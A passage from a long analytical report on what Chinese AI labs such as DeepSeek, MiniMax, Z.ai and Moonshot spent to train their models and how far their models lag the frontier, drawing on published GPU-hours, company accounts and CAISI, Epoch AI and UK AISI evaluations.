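Lambert concludes that distillation contributed at most a relatively small part of K3's performance, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that many others doubt it could explain the model's capabilities. Moonshot says changes to K3's architecture, data and training methods made it about 2.5 times as efficient as K2, released a year earlier. That gain is substantial but slightly below a threefold yearly trend, so on Moonshot's own figures, better research kept the company roughly in step with the field. Its progress toward the frontier must therefore have come partly from more compute, better post-training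 or capability borrowed from other models.

The leading labs can restrict access to the models that others use as teachers. Anthropic found no attempts to distil Mythos 5, which it offers only to selected organisations, and says Zhipu gave up trying to get hacking skills from Fable because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Keeping every strong model private would protect Anthropic much better, but it would lose the revenue that pays for the next one. Lambert doubts that any leading lab will stop selling access soon.

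## What the cheap models cost

All three explanations assume that the cheap models really were cheap. DeepSeek's $5.576 million figure is probably accurate, but it covers only one training run at an assumed rental price. The company's other costs are much larger and much less certain.

### V3's $5.576 million

DeepSeek multiplied V3's GPU-hours by $2, which it assumed to be the hourly rent of an H800. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* breaks the total down by stage:

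| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extending the model to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

The reported GPU-hours are consistent with the other details DeepSeek published. Training on each trillion tokens took 3.7 days on 2,048 chips, or about 180,000 GPU-hours, and V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Epoch AI found no evidence of underreporting and thought the figures were, if anything, high for a model of this design. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general scaling formulas to predict about 2.5 million GPU-hours, within about 10% of the reported total.

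The hourly price is less certain. DeepSeek describes the chips as its own cluster, so the $2 is probably a notional rent rather than one it paid. The scaling paper's cost estimate of $2.9 million implies a rate of only about $1.16 an hour. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for H800s, which would put V3's cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million.

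The exclusion in DeepSeek's report is broad, covering "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment removes or changes one component of a model to measure what it contributes.)

The $10,000 for post-training is the oddest entry. It excludes training the R1-series model that wrote some of V3's reasoning examples, and probably trial runs too. By comparison, *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, reports testing four learning rates for supervised fine-tuning, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. That comes to about 37,000 GPU-hours, seven times V3's reported total for all post-training, even though the Olmo model has fewer active parameters.

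### R1's $294,000

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it did not say how much compute the model had taken. It later added a table to *DeepSeek-R1*, again at $2 an hour:

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating data for fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

This is the cost of turning V3's base model into R1, mostly by reinforcement learning. Someone starting from nothing would also have to pay for V3, which brings the total to about $5.9 million. DeepSeek says it first ran experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model on older A100 chips, but doesn't give their cost.

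Before the table appeared, Epoch AI had estimated R1's cost at about $1 million. It converted its estimate of R1-Zero's training compute into dollars by assuming that the chips ran as efficiently as in pre-training. As a check, it priced the roughly 2 trillion generated tokens at DeepSeek's customer prices and got between $600,000 and $2.2 million.

Epoch AI's estimate was a little over three times too high, but the errors behind it were much larger and partly offset each other. DeepSeek generated about a hundredth as many answers as Epoch AI assumed, yet the R1-Zero stage cost a fifth of the estimate, so each answer cost about 20 times as much as expected. If the answers averaged 8,000 tokens, the chips ran at about 3.5% of their rated 16-bit speed, a tenth of their speed in pre-training. Denain and Wu allow for rates as low as 1% in reinforcement learning, because generating text uses chips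 inefficiently. Outside estimates of this kind can therefore come within a factor of a few partly by luck.

### From one run to a whole lab

Two articles from early 2025 are the main sources for DeepSeek's wider costs. Nathan Lambert's *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* appeared in Interconnects. *DeepSeek Debates*, by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) at SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimated the size of DeepSeek's chip fleet. The table lists costs from the narrowest definition to the broadest.

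| What it covers | Estimate for DeepSeek | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| V3's final run | $5.6 million | DeepSeek's GPU-hours, assumed price |
| Post-training for R1 | $0.3 million | DeepSeek's GPU-hours, assumed price |
| The same, before DeepSeek published its figures | $1 million | Epoch AI, from training details |
| Experiments for V3's pre-training | $11–22 million | Interconnects, 2–4 times the reported compute |
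| Technical staff, per year | $14–28 million | 139 authors at the pay of junior researchers |
| All compute, per year | Hundreds of millions | Interconnects, from outside chip counts |
| All operations, per year | About $500 million | Interconnects, rough guess |
| Servers | $1.6 billion | Patel and colleagues, own model |
| Running those servers | $944 million | Patel and colleagues, own model |

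These figures can't be added together. Some cover one model, others cover a year, and the cost of servers covers several years of use. Yearly compute costs also already include part of the cost of buying the servers.

Lambert's range for experiments is a judgement based on how labs usually work. They test ideas in thousands of small runs, typically on models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, before attempting a large run. Lambert's team fine-tuned about 1,000 models to settle on a post-training method for Tülu 3, and only one of those would count as the final run.

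Other evidence gives a similar range. At the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, final runs took 9.6% to 22.6% of spending on research compute. If DeepSeek's share was similar, the $5.6 million for V3's final run implies total research compute spending of $25–58 million. Lambert's figures imply $17–28 million once the final run is included. The published experiments that Barnett counted account for less than $1 million of either total at V3's prices.

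The staff figure is probably too low. It is the number of technical authors Lambert counted on the V3 paper multiplied by the $100,000–200,000 a year that Epoch AI gives for DeepSeek's junior researchers. Senior people earn more, and Patel and colleagues report an allegation that DeepSeek offered some candidates over $1.3 million. Even by this estimate, a year's salaries probably cost several times as much as V3's final run.

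### The chip fleet

Patel and colleagues believe DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a figure often misquoted as 50,000 H100s. They count about 10,000 H100s and 10,000 H800s. The other 30,000 are presumably H20s, which Nvidia designed for China after the US tightened its export rules. An H20 has more memory than an H100 but only about a seventh of its arithmetic speed, so it is much better suited to running models than to training them. The whole fleet would have about the same total arithmetic speed as 25,000 H100s.

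High-Flyer and DeepSeek shared these chips, which were spread over several sites, and used them for trading, research and serving customers. A total of 50,000 chips is therefore consistent with DeepSeek's statement that it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s.

The estimate comes from SemiAnalysis's own model of the chip market, which it sells to subscribers, and the article names no source inside DeepSeek. SemiAnalysis is more sure of a much lower figure. It is "confident" that DeepSeek has spent more than $500 million on GPUs, which is less than a third of its $1.6 billion estimate for servers. Lambert quotes estimates of 20,000 to 50,000 chips, but these are in A100 equivalents, and a Hopper chip like the H100 is worth about three A100s. The reports of 50,000 chips that Amodei mentioned may go back to the same SemiAnalysis estimate, so they add little support for it.

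DeepSeek's papers name the chips used for particular runs but don't disclose how many it has in total. According to Patel and colleagues, DeepSeek boasted in job advertisements of access to tens of thousands of GPUs without usage limits. Companies have reason to exaggerate their hardware when recruiting and to play it down when publishing papers. Lambert points out that doing more with less is a natural message for a Chinese lab under export controls, and says he would probably say the same in its position.

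The original R1 paper did not report its compute, and Patel and colleagues inferred from this that DeepSeek was hiding a larger fleet of chips. The later disclosure of 147,000 GPU-hours on 512 chips is evidence against that inference. R1 needed a quarter as many chips as V3, for less than two weeks.

If DeepSeek had only the 20,000 H100s and H800s, a year of using them would cost about $350 million at its rate of $2 per GPU-hour, consistent with Lambert's "hundreds of millions". V3's final run would have used 1.6% of those hours, leaving plenty for experiments. DeepSeek would still have had less compute than OpenAI, but its example would be weak evidence of what a lab can do with a few million dollars.

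### Final run against final run

V3 looks much less unusual when compared with other single runs. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, collects the published GPU-hours of several models. The last column gives the cost of each at $2 per GPU-hour, although the chips differ and an H200 usually costs more to rent than an H800.

| Model | Developer | Parameters (active) | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
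|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 671 billion (37 billion) | 2.8 million (H800) | $5.6 million |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | 120 billion (5 billion) | 2.1 million (H100) | $4.2 million |
| Olmo 3.1 | Allen Institute for AI | 32 billion (all) | 1.4 million (H100) | $2.8 million |
| Apertus | Swiss universities | 70 billion (all) | 6 million (H200) | $12 million |

A final training run can cost as little as a few million dollars outside China too. OpenAI, one of the richest labs, trained its open model gpt-oss for less than DeepSeek spent on V3. V3 is still the most impressive of the four models in the table for its date, because none of the other three was at the frontier when it was released, and gpt-oss came out more than half a year after V3.

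At the same price per GPU-hour, training Llama 3.1 405B would have cost about $62 million. The only figure for a leading closed model of the time is Amodei's "a few $10M's" for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The final training runs of the American models people most often compared with V3 therefore probably cost 4 to 11 times as much as V3's. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, according to Denain and Wu. That is about 900 times V3's $5.6 million, but it covers a year of research rather than one training run.

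### Company against company

MiniMax and Z.ai are the best-documented Chinese labs because both sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to publish their accounts. Epoch AI compared their spending with Anthropic's. All figures are in millions of dollars.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
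| Compute for serving customers | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900, with other costs | 48 | 72 |
| Other | – | 86 | 48 |
| Total expenses | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |

The columns cover periods of different lengths. Scaled up to a full year, the two Chinese companies' combined compute spending was about $620 million, and Anthropic's was 11 times that. On research compute alone, Anthropic spent about 7 times as much as the two combined, 22 times as much as MiniMax and 11 times as much as Z.ai. Anthropic's numbers are less reliable because they come from press reports of its internal projections, and Epoch AI calls its own estimates "somewhat speculative".

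Denain and Wu used the same company accounts to find how much research compute went to final training runs. They converted each released model's training FLOP into dollars, using ranges for chip prices and for how efficiently the chips ran. They matched each year's spending to the models that came out a quarter later.

| | Research compute | Share spent on final runs | Final runs | Everything else |
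|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax, year to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | $109 million |
| Z.ai, year to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | $189 million |

The two Chinese labs spent between three and seven times as much on experiments, data generation and unreleased models as on the final training runs for their released ones. The share that MiniMax spent on final runs is particularly uncertain because more than half of that estimated spending could be for one video model, Hailuo 02, which Denain and Wu estimate cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers the share to 12.2%, but that figure is too low because the total still includes the research behind them. Experiments also tend to leave chips idle between jobs, so the difference in computation performed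 is probably smaller than the difference in spending.

The accounts aren't fully comparable either. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* notes that MiniMax owns no training clusters, so its bill for rented compute is close to its full cost. Z.ai owns some hardware, and its published figure covers only what it paid outside suppliers. DeepSeek appears to own most of its chips, so a rental price is a poor guide to how much money it needed upfront.

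Each of these Chinese labs spends perhaps a tenth or a twentieth as much company-wide as a leading American lab, though that is still hundreds of millions of dollars a year. How they build near-frontier models on such budgets still needs explaining.

### Later claims

MiniMax released a reasoning model, M1, in June 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported in a headline that it had cost 200 times less to train than OpenAI's GPT-4. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists a cost of $0.53 million for M1, but that covers only reinforcement learning, which took three weeks on 512 H800 GPUs. Two hundred times that is about $106 million, so Fortune seems to have compared the cost of M1's reinforcement learning with the cost of all of GPT-4's training.

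M1 has 46 billion active parameters, and MiniMax gave an existing model 7.5 trillion more tokens of pre-training before reinforcement learning. The additional pre-training took about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual formula. At V3's rate of arithmetic per GPU-hour, it would cost about $3.4 million, more than six times the advertised figure, not including the original model's pre-training.

In November 2025, CNBC reported that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking cost $4.6 million to train. Moonshot did not comment at first, according to The Star's *Why new model of China's Moonshot AI stirs 'DeepSeek moment' debate* (2025). Its chief executive, Yang Zhilin, soon said that this was "not an official number" and that the cost was hard to quantify because much of it was research and experiments (Lv, 2025, *Moonshot AI's CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*). The figure may be a fair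 estimate of a final run, but nobody outside Moonshot can tell which stages it covers.

The broadest claim comes from the Swiss bank UBS. Its analyst Xiong Wei said in July 2026 that leading Chinese models cost about a tenth as much to train as their top foreign peers, according to *Chinese AI's Cost Advantage Keeps Growing, UBS Securities Says* (Zhang, 2026). The article does not identify the models compared or describe a method. *China's AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals* (Li, 2026) repeats UBS's estimate but does not independently confirm it.

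UBS has also applied the same fraction to other kinds of spending. In December 2025, Xiong put the capital spending of China's big internet companies at about a tenth of their American peers' (Yicai, *China's Tech Giants Keep AI Spending in Check, Making Bubble Unlikely*). In September 2026, UBS said research and development at some Chinese labs may cost less than 10% of what international peers spend (Zhang, in *Chinese AI Models Are Winning on Efficiency, Not Subsidies, UBS Securities Says*). The research and development claim fits Epoch AI's data, in which MiniMax's research compute was about 5% of Anthropic's and Z.ai's about 9%. The claim about training costs can't be checked because the leading American labs don't publish theirs.

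Xiong attributes most of the saving in training costs to better algorithms and engineering, and part of it to smaller models. But a lab with a tenth of the budget will spend less on training no matter how efficient it is. A cost ratio is evidence of efficiency only if the models compared are equally good and were released at the same time.

### V4 without a price

DeepSeek now discloses less about its training costs. *DeepSeek-V4* gives the model's parameter and training token counts, but not the GPU-hours or cost of training.

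V4-Pro's pre-training took 6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²), or 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If DeepSeek got as much arithmetic from each GPU-hour as it did with V3, and paid the same price per GPU-hour, this would have cost roughly $16 million for V4-Pro and $4 million for V4-Flash. The real costs could be much higher or lower, since DeepSeek may have used different chips. V4's training was also less smooth than V3's. DeepSeek had to deal with sudden jumps in prediction error, and one remedy slowed training by about 20% while it was on.

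V4's post-training is harder to price, and was probably a larger share of the total cost than V3's. V4 had more than ten specialist models, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If each cost only as much as R1's post-training, together they would add over $3 million. DeepSeek also built a system that runs hundreds of thousands of simulated computers at once, where its models practise using software. Much of that work runs on ordinary processors, so a count of GPU-hours would not include it.

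### Training costs and prices

A low price doesn't show that a model was cheap to train, although people often assume it does. When R1 was released, it cost $2.20 per million output tokens, while o1 cost $60, about 27 times as much. Epoch AI thought most of the difference came from profit margins, with OpenAI charging far more than its costs and DeepSeek barely more. Rich labs could also charge low prices. Patel and colleagues point out that Google had released a reasoning model a month before R1, at a lower price.

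Prices don't closely track training compute, even within one company. The Decoder lists V4-Pro at $3.48 per million output tokens and V4-Flash at $0.28, so Pro's price is about 12 times Flash's, but Pro took only about four times as much compute to pre-train. GPT-5.5 cost $30 and Claude Opus 4.7 cost $25, but we can't tell from those prices what OpenAI and Anthropic spent on training.

UBS disputes that the low prices are a subsidy. It estimates that Chinese labs charge 10–20% of foreign prices and still have a gross margin (the share of revenue left after serving costs) of 20–40%. Anthropic's gross margin in 2025 was about 40%, according to figures Epoch AI cites. Suppose an American lab charges $100 at a 40% margin and a Chinese lab charges $15 at 30%. Their serving costs are $60 and $10.50, so the American lab spends almost six times as much to provide its service, and the difference in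 margins accounts for little of the price difference. This doesn't contradict Epoch AI's view of R1 and o1, which concerned one pair of models a year and a half earlier.

UBS credits much of this to sparse designs, which activate only some of a model's parameters for each token. It estimates that American models activate 15–30% and Chinese models at most about 10%. But the American figure is a guess about secret designs, and OpenAI's gpt-oss activates only about 4%.

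Gross margins leave out research and training costs. In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax's revenue was $53 million, about 37% of the $142 million it spent on research compute alone, and investors covered the rest of its costs.

A low price per token may not mean a low price for the user. The private bank Lombard Odier argues that a weaker model may need more tokens and more time to finish a task, and that many American models compare favourably on cost per completed task. For example, a model that costs a tenth as much per token but uses three times as many tokens costs 30% as much per task.

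### What disclosure would settle the matter

The Allen Institute for AI reports how long each stage of Olmo 3 took, including trial runs, evaluations and days lost to unstable hardware, because it considers a single dollar figure misleading. MiniMax and Z.ai instead publish their company-wide spending on research compute. If one developer disclosed both, readers could see the cost of training a model and of the research needed to develop it.

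The most useful number about DeepSeek would be the total GPU-hours it used for research between the releases of V2 and V3, broken down by chip type and including failed runs and data generation. A total near 10 million would mean DeepSeek developed V3 with about $20 million of compute, which would strongly support the view that its research was unusually efficient. A total of 150 million, most of what 20,000 chips can provide in a year, would mean about $300 million. In that case, DeepSeek would look like a well-equipped lab that had spent heavily on research to make V3's final run cheap.

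Outsiders would also need to know how many chips DeepSeek had left for research, after subtracting those used for High-Flyer's trading and for serving DeepSeek's customers. For models trained on other models' outputs, the accounts should list the tokens collected and the price paid for them, though that price would not include the cost of training the teacher model. Comparing efficiency also requires the same figures from an American lab. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published GPU-hours for their leading models, so the cost of those models is even less certain than that of the low-cost ones.

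## How far behind the frontier they are

People disagree about how far the cheap models are behind the frontier. They usually measure the gap as a capability lag, the time between a frontier model reaching a level of capability and another lab's model reaching it. For V4-Pro, released on 24 April 2026, DeepSeek's own report gives a lag of 3 to 6 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the model that month and found a lag of about 8 months.

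DeepSeek's figure covers only standard reasoning benchmarks. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, V4-Pro beats GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were four to five months old, and falls slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were about two months old. In DeepSeek's internal tests of agent work, in which a model uses software tools over many steps, V4-Pro did better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and approached Opus 4.5, which implies a lag of five to seven months on such work. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, treats DeepSeek's estimate as broadly consistent with an American lead of about seven months.

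CAISI reads DeepSeek's published scores as showing that V4-Pro matches Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which would put it about two months behind the frontier. CAISI contrasts its own result with this claim, which is stronger than the one DeepSeek made.

### How CAISI measured the lag

CAISI borrowed its method, item response theory, from research on exams, where it estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of questions at the same time. CAISI treated each AI model as a student and each benchmark task as a question. In the version it chose, the only thing that distinguishes one task from another is its difficulty. The probability that model i solves task j is

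pᵢⱼ = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

where θᵢ is the model's capability and δⱼ the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model succeeds half the time. CAISI converts capability to an Elo scale, like the one for chess ratings, on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by 10. It fitted the formula to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, drew trend lines through the leading American and Chinese models, and read off how many months apart they were.

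CAISI tested V4-Pro on nine benchmarks in five domains, giving each domain equal weight and each benchmark equal weight within its domain. It fixed the suite in advance, so it could not pick tests on which V4-Pro happened to do badly. Two of the benchmarks were held out, meaning their questions are not public. PortBench, which CAISI built, tests whether a model can rewrite command-line programs in another programming language. The other, the semi-private part of the ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-2, tests abstract reasoning. A few outside parties may have seen its questions.

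CAISI ran V4-Pro on rented chips with DeepSeek's recommended settings. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA, so a faulty setup is unlikely to explain the results. These are the percentages of tasks solved:

| Domain | Benchmark | V4-Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32 | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 74 | 73 | 79 | 81 |
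| Software | PortBench (held out) | 44 | 41 | 60 | 78 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 74 | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| Science | GPQA Diamond | 90 | 87 | 91 | 96 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | 46 | – | 63 | 79 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97 | 90 | 92 | 100 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 93 | 95 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96 | 92 | 94 | 99 |
| Overall | Elo, with 95% interval | 800 ± 28 | 749 ± 46 | 999 ± 27 | 1260 ± 28 |

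CAISI estimated V4-Pro's cyber score from a subset of the tasks.

GPT-5.5's 460-point lead means that its odds of solving a task are about 14 times V4-Pro's. On a task that V4-Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time. The percentages in the table show smaller gaps because every benchmark includes some tasks that are easy for both models or too hard for both. V4-Pro's 51-point lead over GPT-5.4 mini, one of OpenAI's small models, is within the combined margin of error.

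Overall, CAISI judges V4-Pro to be about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old. If the frontier rose by 460 points in those eight months, V4-Pro's 28-point margin of error equals only about two weeks of progress, so random error is too small to explain why CAISI and DeepSeek disagree. The disagreement comes mostly from the choice of tests.

### Tuning, ceilings and long tasks

V4-Pro is close to the frontier in science and mathematics. It beat Opus 4.6, then less than three months old, on FrontierScience and all three mathematics contests. But it was more than 30 points behind GPT-5.5 on the held-out tests, possibly because DeepSeek tuned it towards public benchmarks. Epoch AI cites evidence that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, tend to do worse than closed models on private tests, and considers such tuning a plausible reason.

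GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, scored 73% on SWE-Bench Verified, a public software test, and 41% on PortBench, a private one. V4-Pro scored 74% and 44%. V4-Pro's drop from the public test to the private one is no larger than GPT-5.4 mini's, so PortBench may be better at separating strong models from middling ones. But V4-Pro beats GPT-5.4 mini by 3 to 7 points on GPQA and the mathematics contests. That lead could come from tuning, a deliberate emphasis on mathematics, or training on a stronger model's outputs.

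The gap on public tests is also small partly because both groups of models score close to the maximum. On GPQA, V4-Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%, which means V4-Pro got two and a half times as many questions wrong.

The kind of work matters too. In 2025, CAISI tested DeepSeek's V3.1, which came out two weeks after GPT-5, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. It found that the best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than V3.1. CAISI later published scores for all three models:

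| Benchmark | What it tests | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 89.0 | 89.3 | 89.8 |
| GPQA | Science | 79.3 | 83.8 | 86.9 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 86.2 | 93.1 | 91.8 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 77.6 | 84.3 | 91.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software repairs | 54.8 | 56.2 | 63.0 |
| CVE-Bench | Hacking | 36.7 | 50.5 | 65.6 |
| Cybench | Hacking | 40.0 | 40.0 | 73.5 |

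Both Chinese models nearly matched GPT-5 on general knowledge but were far behind on hacking. The two hacking benchmarks are public, and any tuning towards them would have raised the scores. At least part of the weakness therefore seems to be in long tasks with many steps, whether or not the questions are secret.

### Objections to CAISI's estimate

CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, which also administers the chip export controls. When CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek's V3.1, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said it was clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The department has an interest in that conclusion, but CAISI has also published results favorable to DeepSeek, such as its finding that V4-Pro cost less to use than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. Some people in Chinese AI are also pessimistic about the gap. Epoch AI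 quotes Tang Jie of Z.ai as saying that it may be widening.

Outsiders can't inspect PortBench, and CAISI had not described it in detail when it published the scores. Some secrecy is unavoidable, because a test stops being held out once its questions are public. V4-Pro did about as badly on ARC-AGI-2, a test CAISI did not write.

Another complaint is about token budgets. CAISI allowed 1 million tokens per task on PortBench and the cyber test and 500,000 on SWE-Bench Verified, using a weighted count. It says its SWE-Bench scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its budgets, prompts and agent software. All the models had the same limits, which can penalise a model that needs more tokens to reach an answer. V4-Pro's tokens are cheap, so a user could afford to give it more.

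Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested open models' hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, a model five months older. That lag is smaller than CAISI's overall figure, even though CAISI found V4-Pro weak in this domain. But in a simulated attack on a company network, with up to 100 million tokens, V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of hacking ability. UK AISI did little to get the best out of the open models and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly.

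The most serious objection is to CAISI's weighting. Cyber and abstract reasoning have one benchmark each, so each gets 20% of the total weight, while each mathematics contest gets less than 7%. V4-Pro did badly on both of the heavily weighted tests, but it beats GPT-5 by 3 to 11 points on the four benchmarks that appear in both CAISI tables. If CAISI ran those four the same way each time, its judgement that V4-Pro is only about as good as GPT-5 must come from the other five, especially the cyber test and the two held-out ones. Someone who cares mainly about contest mathematics could reasonably put the lag at under three months.

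### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) is a partial check on CAISI, because a private research group compiles it and combines the tests differently. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, model a score on a benchmark as

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is a slope, which measures how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. CAISI's formula has no slope, so it assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally well. Ho and colleagues fitted theirs to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Many of those scores came from other testers with different setups, whereas CAISI controlled its token budgets and agent software.

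Both methods reduce capability to a single number, which Ho and colleagues accept is a simplification. Claude models, for example, tend to do better on SWE-Bench Verified than their overall capability predicts, and worse on a test that uses images.

The index sets GPT-5 at 150, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. V4-Pro scores 149.2, just below GPT-5, which supports CAISI's estimate. The table gives the time from when Epoch AI's frontier trend line passed each model's score to that model's release. The ranges allow for uncertainty in the model's score but not in the trend.

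| Model | Release | ECI | Lag in months | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 2.2 | 1–4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | 6.3 | 5–8 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | 149.2 | 9.2 | 8–11 |
| MiniMax-M3 | June 2026 | 147.8 | 11.8 | 9–15 |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | June 2026 | 152.0 | 8.6 | 7–10 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 5.1 | 3–7 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | August 2026 | 156.4 | 6.4 | 5–8 |
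| DeepSeek V4-Pro, updated | August 2026 | 155.2 | 7.9 | 6–9 |

R1, the most famous of the low-cost models, was closer to the frontier than any of the later ones, so it is a poor guide to how close such labs usually get. Its smaller gap fits Amodei's explanation of why labs could copy o1 so quickly.

Published averages differ partly because analysts measure the lag differently. Epoch AI puts the average lag of Chinese models since 2023 at seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. For open-weight models between January and May 2026, it gives four months. It counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the older frontier model in at least 5% of resampled versions of the data. If the open model's central estimate must be higher than the frontier model's, the lag grows to six months. The average gap over the same period was 8 points, or about seven months at a rate of 14 points a year.

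Other estimates fall in the same range. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimates that open models are four to eight months behind, and Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites Mozilla for the four-month figure.

### Kimi K3

Kimi K3 is the best evidence for a smaller lag. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* cites Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who argues that K3 overturned the usual estimate of six to eight months and that the gap is now a matter of weeks.

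The estimated lag depends heavily on the index. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the Substack writer scaling01 (2026) calculated a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI. K3 is strong at agent work and short coding problems, which make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. Scaling01 considers the Artificial Analysis index a good guide to everyday usefulness and the ECI a better measure of general capability.

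Moonshot's own choice of tests was favourable too. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, but 24 of those 35 tested vision or agent work. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) finds K3 somewhat brittle and suspects that Moonshot tuned it to benchmarks in a way that harmed its performance elsewhere. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, a competitor of Moonshot. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi also thinks K3 is probably better on benchmarks than in practice, and puts it at least four months behind the frontier, with a median guess of six.

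The British and American institutes tested K3's hacking skills together in July (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). One test used 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, while the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In the simulated network attack, K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts.

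These results confirm that K3 improved on earlier Chinese models but was still well behind the frontier in cyber capabilities. They are preliminary, and K3's overall cyber rating comes from a single benchmark. K3 uses a lot of tokens, so the 100-million-token limit may have stopped some of its network attacks early.

The two August models in the ECI table were at least as far behind the frontier as K3. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

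All these lags compare a new model with older ones, so they don't measure how long a follower will need to reach today's frontier. By extending the ECI trends, scaling01 estimated that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview about 11 months after its announcement in April 2026. Release dates can also understate a lead. Anthropic's staff, for example, had access to Mythos Preview six weeks before the announcement.

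### Converting months into compute

A lag can be converted into an estimate of a lab's compute efficiency. Suppose a follower's model today matches the leader's model of t months ago, and the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of G each year. The leader is then ahead in effective compute by a factor of G^(t/12). If the leader also has R times as much training compute, then

follower's efficiency ÷ leader's efficiency = R ÷ G^(t/12)

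If training compute grows fivefold a year and compute efficiency threefold, for example, effective compute grows 15-fold a year (G = 15). Over eight months it grows by a factor of 15^(8/12), or about 6.1, so a leader eight months ahead has about 6.1 times the follower's effective compute. If the follower used a tenth of the leader's training compute, it must be 10 ÷ 6.1, or about 1.6 times, as efficient as the leader. With a four-month lag, the leader has only about 2.5 times the follower's effective compute, and the follower must be about 4.1 times as efficient.

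The table repeats the calculation for other growth rates. It assumes throughout that the follower has a tenth of the leader's compute.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Follower's relative efficiency, 8-month lag | Follower's relative efficiency, 4-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 5× | 3.4 | 5.8 |
| 10× | 2.2 | 4.6 |
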